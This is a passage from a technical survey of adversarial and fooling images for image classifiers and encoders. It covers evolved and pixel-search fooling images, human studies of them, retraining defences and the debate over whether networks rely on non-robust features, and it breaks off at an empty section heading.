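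A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images may have been unusually hard for these models too, because the models resemble those the images were designed to make disagree. But the more robust models among the 17 did not agree with people detectably more than the less robust ones did. Adversarial training controls what a network does on images that differ slightly from its training photographs, and most of these images were far from any photograph.

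## Fooling images and the view that they display part of what the network learned

Adversarial examples start from photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels or simple abstract shapes and searched for any image that a convolutional network would label with high confidence. They had hoped to get recognizable pictures. Instead they mostly got images that people could not identify, which the networks nevertheless labelled as starfish, baseballs or handwritten digits, often with near certainty. They called these fooling images. They took them as evidence that networks and people recognize objects differently, but they also argued that many of the images contain real features of the class and so show part of what the network has learned. (The same three researchers wrote the 2019 survey of feature visualization.)

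### Evolving one image for every class

The experiments used two trained networks, a copy of AlexNet with a top-1 error of 42.6% and LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, with an error of 0.94%.

Nguyen and colleagues found the images with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make randomly altered copies of a set of candidates, score each copy, and keep those that score highest. The score was the network's confidence in a class. Unlike activation maximization, this search uses no gradients, so it needs only the confidences from the network.

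Their algorithm, MAP-Elites (short for multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites), handles all the classes in a single run:

1. Set up an archive with one place for each class, which means 1000 places for ImageNet and ten for MNIST.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and make a copy with random changes.
3. Give the copy to the network and record its confidence in every class.
4. Put the copy in the place of any class for which its confidence beats that of the image now there.
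5. Return to step 2.

One copy can become the best image so far for several classes at once, and descendants of the best "lizard" may become the best "spaniel". Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving an image for one class at a time gave the same results but took more computation.

The algorithm alters a description of the image, and they tried two kinds of description. The direct encoding is simply a list of pixel values. For ImageNet it has three numbers for each of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 in all, and every number starts out random. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing when the algorithm makes a copy, and this chance halves every 1000 generations. (A generation is one batch of new copies.)

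The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes the position (x, y) of a pixel and outputs its colour. Running it once for every position produces the whole image. Each of its units applies a sine, a sigmoid, a Gaussian or a linear function. A Gaussian of x has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, so it makes the image symmetrical, while a sine of y repeats the pattern from top to bottom. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, functions and connections. It starts with no hidden units and adds them over time, so it tries simple patterns first. Changing one weight can alter the whole image, whereas a change under the direct encoding affects only individual pixels.

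CPPNs can produce recognizable images. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation, and had named the results after the objects they saw in them. When Nguyen and colleagues gave some of these images to AlexNet, its top prediction was often related to the name the visitor had chosen. The limits of the encoding therefore cannot fully explain why evolution guided by AlexNet's predictions produced unrecognizable images.

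### Digits and ImageNet classes

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each digit, an image that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. These images all looked like static. After a few generations, CPPNs produced images that LeNet labelled with the same confidence. These had more strokes and regular shapes, but people could not read them as digits either.

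Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had learned from only 60,000 images. AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million, and it was harder to fool with the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1000 classes was only 21.59%. But for 45 classes, the search found noise-like images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and many images reached 99.99%.

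The same network's median confidence on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for the photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A threshold on confidence would therefore not separate the typical CPPN image from a correctly labelled photograph.

The search did worst on cats and dogs, which make up about 130 of the 1000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. AlexNet was trained on far more photographs of cats and dogs than of cars, for example, so it may have overfitted less on them. Softmax may also be responsible, because an image can get high confidence for "Japanese spaniel" only if it scores much lower for "Blenheim spaniel" and every other breed. Both explanations could be true, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test either.

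### Confidence and class score

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent, repeating the search of Simonyan and colleagues with some changes. They wanted to know how strongly such images fool a network, and the 2013 paper gives no confidences for its class images. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

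However, the 2013 search maximized the raw class score under a penalty on large pixel values, and the 2014 search maximized the confidence, at first without any penalty. For a class to reach 99.99% confidence when the other 999 classes all have the same score, its own score must be higher by

ln(0.9999 / 0.0001) + ln(999) ≈ 9.2 + 6.9 = 16.1

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so an image with 99.99% confidence for "goose" may have a lower goose score than an ordinary photograph of a goose if its other scores are low enough. Nguyen and colleagues report confidences but not class scores. Their result shows that near-certain answers don't require a recognizable image, but not that the class images of 2013 would get them, or that an unrecognizable image can match a photograph's raw score. These limits also apply to the evolved images, because evolution also selected for confidence.

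The choice of objective also affects what appears in an image. Searching for a high raw score for "hartebeest" can favour features that hartebeests share with impalas, while searching for high confidence favours features that distinguish hartebeests from other classes. Nguyen and colleagues searched for high confidence, so their images are worse depictions of a class but arguably better evidence of how the network tells classes apart.

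They then added constraints. When they shrank the pixel values by 1% at every step, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence was 98.6%. With smaller steps and more blurring, some pictures became even clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence. Starting from different random noise produced different images for the same class. Simonyan and colleagues started from one fixed image, so they could not have seen this variety.

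### The argument that the images are visualizations

AlexNet does not have to represent a whole baseball if red stitching on white is enough to separate baseballs from everything else in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues argued that an evolutionary algorithm searching for images that such a network classifies confidently needs to produce only "features that are unique to, or discriminative for, a class", and that theirs did this. Their baseball image has red stitching on a white background, their starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their remote control image has a grid of buttons. People would not guess the labels from the images, but once they know a label, they can often see why the network assigned it.

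An image of stitching without a ball is a fair picture of a network that relies on stitching and doesn't require a ball. People's failure to recognize the image is also informative, because it shows which properties of a baseball the network doesn't need. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly described their CPPN search as "a novel technique to visualize the features learned by DNNs" (deep neural networks).

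Several kinds of evidence suggest that fooling images display part of what the network learned. In 50 independent runs on MNIST, images that LeNet labelled as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images it labelled as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The evolutionary search also kept producing similar patterns for 3 and 8, and an 8 is roughly a 3 joined to its mirror image. Separate runs would be unlikely to produce shapes that make sense for the digits if the search had exploited arbitrary quirks of LeNet.

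On ImageNet, the images for different classes looked very different. Nguyen and colleagues thought this significant because evolution could have produced nearly identical images for all 1000 classes, given that Szegedy and colleagues had shown that changes too small to see can switch a label. Closely related classes did get similar images within a run. One pattern received high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small fluffy dog. Another run found a different pattern for the same lizards, which suggests that the network relies on several features for each class and that a single image shows only some of them.

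They also tested whether the repeated elements in many of the CPPN images came only from the encoding, which favours regular patterns. They deleted some of the copies and ran the images through the network again. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised it, even though a real remote control, for example, has a limited number of buttons. They concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall arrangement of an object. The experiment supports this for the images they edited, but the drops were small, and an encoding that readily produces repetition would make repetition common even if it raised the confidence only slightly.

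Finally, they tested transfer by training two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights, evolving 1000 CPPN images against each, and giving the images to the other network. On average, both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% by chance. However, both networks were more than 99% confident for only 6.1% of the images, and when they agreed on the label, the network used in the evolution was almost always the more confident. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreement fell to 20.7% for images evolved against GoogLeNet and 17.3% for images evolved against AlexNet. Evolving images against the averaged confidence of three networks of different design also worked. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 classes had reached 90%.

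So some features of an evolved image affect many networks trained on ImageNet, while others affect only the network that guided the search, and the image alone doesn't show which are which.

### Whether people can see the features

If fooling images contain real features of their class, people should be able to match them with their labels at least some of the time. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this on 48 of the CPPN images. They told about 200 people that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to guess the label. When people chose between the network's label and the label of another image, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. With eight of the noise-like images, people again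 matched images to labels more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone suggest an explanation that fits the view of Nguyen and colleagues. People have separate concepts for looking like a dog and being one, and they can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. A network that must choose one of 1000 labels picks the one that fits best. On this account, a fooling image labeled "bagel" looks like a bagel, but the network has no label for something that only looks like one.

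Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many people did better than chance, which can be a large share even when agreement with the network is weak. When people could choose among all 48 labels, 88% of them did better than chance, but on average they picked the network's label for only 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would have done better than chance even if blindfolded. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, plainly show the object and account for much of the agreement. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

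In one new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", people had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten images, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. Another experiment used two evolved images for each class, which the network labelled with equal confidence. Other participants had judged one of them most typical of the class and the other least typical. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical images and below chance on the least typical. For evolved digits in the direct encoding, agreement was exactly at chance.

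The volcano image best shows how far the view of Nguyen and colleagues holds. AlexNet presumably uses the orange curve, since people who see it can rule out most of the other labels. But lighters and table lamps are also ImageNet classes, and AlexNet still gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence. Something else in the image must have led it to choose that label, and the participants either could not see it or did not connect it with volcanoes. The visible features in a fooling image are a clue to what the network uses, but they don't account for its confidence.

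### Discriminative and generative models

None of this explains why a network should be nearly certain about static. Nguyen and colleagues thought the likeliest reason lay in the difference between two kinds of model. A discriminative model, such as AlexNet, learns only p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, X) of the label and the image together. From this one can work out both the probability of the label and p(X), which measures how likely such an image is to occur at all:

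p(y|X) = p(y, X) / p(X)

Suppose there are only two classes, and a generative model gives a certain pattern of static a joint probability of 10⁻³⁰ with "lion" and 10⁻³⁴ with "library". Then p(X) is about 10⁻³⁰, so the image is extremely unlikely. But lion is 10,000 times as likely as library, so p(lion|X) is about 99.99%. A discriminative model learns only p(lion|X), so it can compare the two labels correctly and still have no information that the image is neither.

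Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of the space of all images, divided by boundaries into a territory for each class. The real photographs of a class fill only a small part of its territory. An adversarial example lies close to a photograph, just across a boundary. A fooling image lies inside the territory of a class, far from the boundary and from all the photographs of that class. Training moves the boundaries to separate the photographs of different classes, but doesn't limit how far a territory extends beyond them.

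The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues adds a reason why confidence should be high in the empty region. A linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data in the right direction, so the most extreme scores occur far from any photograph. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular points, should not have this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to networks trained on MNIST. An ordinary maxout network gave some digit more than 50% probability for 98.35% of them, and a radial basis function network did so for none. (They also inferred that the geometric structure in the evolved images comes from the search and not from the network.)

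If the diagnosis is correct, a generative model could be harder to fool, because a low p(X) would be a reason to distrust its label. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of 2014 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a partial test on MNIST with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that also classifies digits well, with an error of 0.88%. It classifies with its own inference procedure, so its mistakes could not come from a separate discriminative classifier. When they altered the test digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, the model misclassified 97.5% of them.

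This disproves the idea that learning to model the images is enough to make a classifier robust, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that another form of generative training might still help. The test also doesn't quite address Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to use p(X) to discount the model's answer, because it counted wrong labels and the paper doesn't report what p(X) the model gave the altered digits. Those digits were also adversarial examples, which lie close to real digits. Fooling images lie far from real digits, and there p(X) should be a much better warning sign. So the reply is strong for adversarial examples, but it doesn't settle whether p(X) would help with fooling images.

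### Retraining with fooling images

One remedy is to train a network on fooling images with a label of their own. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST, filled it with 6,000 CPPN images that had fooled LeNet, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. Newly evolved images fooled this network too. The researchers added those images to the class and retrained, repeating this until they had 15 networks. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Median confidence on newly evolved images dropped to between 72% and 76% for two intermediate networks, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

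On ImageNet, retraining did help. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added 9,000 CPPN images as a 1001st class, about seven times as many as in any other class, and the network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall. They suspected that retraining worked better here because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

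The retrained network had learned mainly to recognize CPPN images. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder, unlike any it had seen in training, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. A network that had learned to withhold familiar labels from meaningless patterns should have treated recognizable pictures differently. The defence may therefore fail against fooling images from another kind of search.

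### Fooling images on newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They ran each search at the original length and again with 50,000 trial images per class. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and learns how they relate instead of sliding filters across the image.

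They also introduced a simpler method, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, changes a randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random number, and keeps the change if the confidence in the target class rises. It repeats this 50,000 times for each class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | Trial images per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
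| CPPN, original length | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, longer | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, original length | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, longer | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet figures at the original search length are close to those of 2014. But with the longer search, noise-like images fool AlexNet as thoroughly as CPPN images do. The large gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between the two encodings came mostly from how quickly each search makes progress. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks to fool with noise. SPOOF needed to change only 1.25% to 3.62% of the image, depending on the network. For the two convolutional networks, SPOOF's mean confidence (75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50) was lower than its median, so it worked less well on some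 classes.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with a class for fooling images and found that this gave little protection. SPOOF, now with 150,000 trials per class, reached median confidences of 97% or more on all three networks. The CPPN search at its original length still reached 83.97% on AlexNet, where Nguyen and colleagues had seen a fall to 11.7%. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas the 2014 experiment trained a whole network for ten days. Retraining clearly helped in only one case, ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%.

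ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were already several years old in 2025. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested two image encoders, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, a 2025 model trained on images without captions. Many current systems use image encoders for search and filtering. An encoder converts an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a system judges how well the image matches a text or another image by the similarity of their embeddings. The method was almost the same as SPOOF, but it began with a white image and kept any change that brought the embedding closer to the target.

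For OpenCLIP, the targets were the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", one for each ImageNet class. 94.1% of the images matched their own caption better than any of the other 999. Each image had a few hundred altered colour values, about 0.29% of the total, and looked like a blank page with scattered coloured dots. The images' average similarity to their captions was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. DINOv3 has no captions, so the targets were average embeddings of photographs, and 85.8% of the images matched their own class best. The success rate was 96.5% for the smallest DINOv3 model tested and 72.5% for the largest. The same number of random dots did no better than chance.

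Gupta and colleagues did not test chat models that accept images. The dots also transferred to other encoders far less well than the evolved patterns of 2014 did between classifiers. Images made for OpenCLIP matched the right class only 0.6% of the time in DINOv3 and 1.1% of the time in a second OpenCLIP model with a different patch size. Mild JPEG compression or a small crop made most of them fail.

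## The view that networks use real patterns people do not notice

The visible traces of a class in a fooling image don't explain the network's confidence, and people can't see the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues added to photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks respond to real patterns in these cases. On their account, photographs contain patterns that reliably go with a class, that people don't notice, and that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the ones people use. An adversarial example is then a photograph in which the attack has reversed some of the patterns people don't notice.

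This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses one of them affects both networks. Ilyas and colleagues thought that linearity, the cause Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed, could not be the full explanation, because less linear classifiers had not proved more robust.

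### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A measure of how furry an image is would be one example. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images x and their labels. The feature then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

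E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ from zero upward.

A classifier might use only two measurements, both normally distributed within each class. Measurement A averages +5 for one class and −5 for the other, and B averages +0.2 and −0.2. An attacker can change either by up to 0.4.

| | Measurement A | Measurement B |
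| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation within a class | 5 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.65 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy after the worst change | 82% | 2% |

Feature B predicts the class better, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training favours B because it selects features only for how well they predict the class. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst allowed perturbation, which penalizes reliance on B.

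For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights a, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what the attack costs. If s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over all the data and ε limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, the usefulness left after the attack is

E[y · f(x)] − ε‖a‖/s

The loss is large when the weights are large compared with how much the sum naturally varies. For B, s is 0.224, so the attack causes a loss of 0.4/0.224, or 1.79, and 0.89 becomes −0.89.

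### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the steps were as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
3. Follow the network's gradient for 100 steps to find a change to the photograph that makes the network assign it to the target class. The change may have an L2 norm of at most 0.5, which averages a little over two of the 255 steps in each pixel value.
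4. Put the altered photograph in a new training set, with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on this set alone, in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new set looks like photographs with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues made two versions. In the random-label set, they chose the target class at random, so a picture's visible content had almost nothing to do with its label. In the shifted-label set, the target was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". A network that learned from the visible content of the shifted-label set would call birds cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong.

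They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, frogs and insects. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more informative figure, because the visible evidence in that training set always pointed to the wrong answer. The network did learn some of that evidence. It gave 16.2% of the test photographs the label one place further along the list, as it would have learned to do from the birds labelled "cat".

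As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the shifted-label set with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. Accuracy on the true labels fell to 5.8%, and 65.5% of the answers were now the shifted labels. A new network therefore learns very little from perturbations made against a network that doesn't rely on non-robust features, and learns the visible content instead. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different network designs on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

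### How wrong labels can teach the right answer

A linear example makes the result less mysterious. Suppose the images of two classes average +μ and −μ, and the original classifier's weights point along μ. Each altered image is x + εtμ/‖μ‖, where t is its new label, +1 or −1. A very simple way to train a linear classifier is to multiply each training image by its label and use the average of the results as the weights. With random labels, the original images cancel out and the average is

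εμ/‖μ‖

This is the original classifier's direction, so the new classifier gives the same answers. With shifted labels, t is always −y, and the average is

(ε − ‖μ‖) μ/‖μ‖

The weights now point the right way only if ε is larger than ‖μ‖, that is, if the permitted change can move an average image of one class past the midpoint between the classes. In the two-measurement example, an attacker with a limit of 0.4 can do this for B but not for A. Training on the shifted-label set therefore gives weights that point the right way for non-robust features and the wrong way for robust ones.

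The calculation is only an illustration, because a deep network's gradient differs from image to image. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a linear classifier for two normally distributed classes can reach perfect test accuracy even when the perturbations are so strong that almost all its training data is mislabelled. It also warns that this does not hold for CIFAR-10, so the argument there depends on experiments.

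### Unrecognizable images that a network can learn from

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. For each photograph x, they started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. They were looking for the image x_r that minimizes

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

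where g(x) is the list of activations for x. The new image kept the label of x. If g comes from an adversarially trained network, the new images should contain mainly robust features. If it comes from an ordinary network, they should contain whatever that network uses.

They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs and under attack.

| Training set | Unaltered | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
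| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Images matched through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Images matched through an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary photographs, with adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the third set produced a fairly robust network, so the choice of training images can reduce vulnerability without any change in the training method. The effect was smaller when Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. One such network was only 12.37% accurate when the attack could change each pixel value by a limited amount.

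The images matched through an ordinary network matter most for visualization because the search that produced them closely resembles activation maximization. The search follows a gradient to an image that produces chosen activations, constrained only to keep pixel values in the valid range. To a person, the results look like the unrelated photographs the search started from, yet a network trained only on these images labelled 87.68% of real test photographs correctly. When the search started from random noise, the images were as unrecognizable as the static that fooled AlexNet, and accuracy was 45.60%, still far above chance. Evidently, an image that people cannot recognize can contain much of what a network uses to classify photographs.

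Image priors make visual explanations easier to read, but Ilyas and colleagues argued that the priors also hide predictive features that the network relies on. They concluded that as long as networks use non-robust features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

The two-measurement example shows how this can happen. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 5/25, or 0.2, and B a weight of 0.2/0.01, or 20. A faithful picture of the weights shows almost nothing but B. Someone who dislikes the picture and adds a constraint that suppresses B will get a picture of A, which is easier to read but describes a different classifier. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for normally distributed data, that adversarial training has much the same effect on the classifier itself. The classifier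 then behaves as if every measurement varied more than it does. If training added 1 to both variances, the weights would be about 0.19 and 0.20, and A would count as much as B. They therefore thought the constraint belongs in the training, where it changes what the network uses, and not in the explanation. (Robust networks do yield more recognizable images, and researchers disagree about why.)

Their conclusion is too strong in one respect. The network trained on shifted labels also learned some of the visible content, and ordinary networks use both visible features and ones people don't notice. A recognizable visualization can therefore accurately show part of what a network uses, though it can't show how large that part is. An optimized image that looks like noise isn't necessarily accurate, because an error peculiar to one network would look like noise too.

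### Objections and replies

Three months after the paper appeared, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on it, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments, with no failed attempts. Two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, rebuilt from scratch the experiment that used apparently wrong labels. The dispute was therefore about what the results mean.

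One worry was that the perturbations contain faint versions of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. In a random-label set, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack always moves it 0.1 toward the label, and a network could learn from that. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.3% for the full network. He regarded this as a weak lower bound, since a deep network might extract more.

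With the shifted-label set, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. In the cat and dog example, the feature has a correlation of −1 with the shifted label before the attack and −0.9 after it, so learning from it still gives the wrong answer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the original researchers designed the shifted-label set for this reason. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy obtained with that set.

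In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace argued that networks can learn useful patterns from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, had it label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. He also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels read 91.04% of real digits correctly.

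Wallace concluded that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one from its answers, even wrong ones. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it is distillation but rejected this as an objection, because the old network's features must be good if they make the new one accurate on real photographs. They also suggested that Wallace's wrong labels make visible sense, as when a network calls a horse on a green background a frog because frogs often appear on green. That cannot explain the results on the shifted-label set, where the label depended only on the true class and the visible content always indicated a different class. The linear calculation above supports both sides, since the new classifier copies the old one's direction and is accurate because the old one was.

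The most damaging objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing that another could learn from. To do this, he trained ten more networks of the same design and searched for a change that minimizes

loss(target network, wrong label) + average loss(ten other networks, true label)

The change has to make the target network misclassify the image while the other ten networks still classify it correctly. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. The table gives his results for perturbations with a limited L2 norm.

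| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Draws the same wrong label from a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fool the target network almost every time, but they don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real photographs. In his words, "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them".

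Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argued, have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and fitting the mislabelled examples created the weakness. Overfitting is one possible cause of such a weakness. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and the features overlap.

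Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from features, so removing faults from networks will not eliminate adversarial examples. They had not claimed that the dataset alone causes them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. This fits their view that transfer comes from shared features.

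This reply holds for the weaker form of the title claim, but it leaves open how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from features. Engstrom and colleagues also relied on the finding that a network trained on the shifted-label set prefers the non-robust features to the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication shows that this depends on the attack. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value, his standard attack produced a training set from which a new network learned 40.4% of the shifted labels and 23.7% of the true ones. The 23.7% is still more than twice what guessing would give, despite misleading visible evidence, but the network did not prefer the non-robust features.

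Goh and Nakkiran both noticed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Goh showed that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because any function counts as a feature. One can take a robust feature and change its values only at images that never occur naturally, which leaves it just as useful but not at all robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their framework allows Goh's mixtures, but answered that the shifted-label experiment excludes them. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the predictive part with the wrong label. The experiment is therefore better evidence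 than the definition, and "non-robust feature" is best understood as whatever a network learned from the shifted-label set.

### Whether the patterns matter to other training methods

All these experiments trained networks on labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They trained networks with contrastive learning, where a network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, where it learns to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, where it learns to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal activations.

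They measured relative usefulness, the accuracy a training method obtains from an altered training set divided by the accuracy it obtains from ordinary photographs. For each altered set, they took the lowest value among the four training methods, including ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for the set containing robust features and 0.307 for the set containing non-robust features. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design.

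Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one way of training, rather than real features. They compared these shortcuts to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training data so that a network will associate it with a class.

The transfer result limits the claim that every network learns the same non-robust features. It also suggests that an image showing what a supervised network uses may reveal little about a network trained another way. The conclusion that the features aren't real is harder to accept, because the patterns that networks learned from the shifted-label set improved their accuracy on ordinary test photographs, where planted backdoors don't occur.

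The test also puts self-supervised methods at a disadvantage. In the non-robust set, each image looks like a random photograph but carries the label of another one. A method that never sees labels will mostly learn the visible content, which is unrelated to the label, so its features give the linear classifier fitted afterwards little information about the label. The low score shows that these methods miss the faint patterns when there is something more prominent to learn, but the patterns may still predict the class.

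### Whether the patterns are meaningless to people

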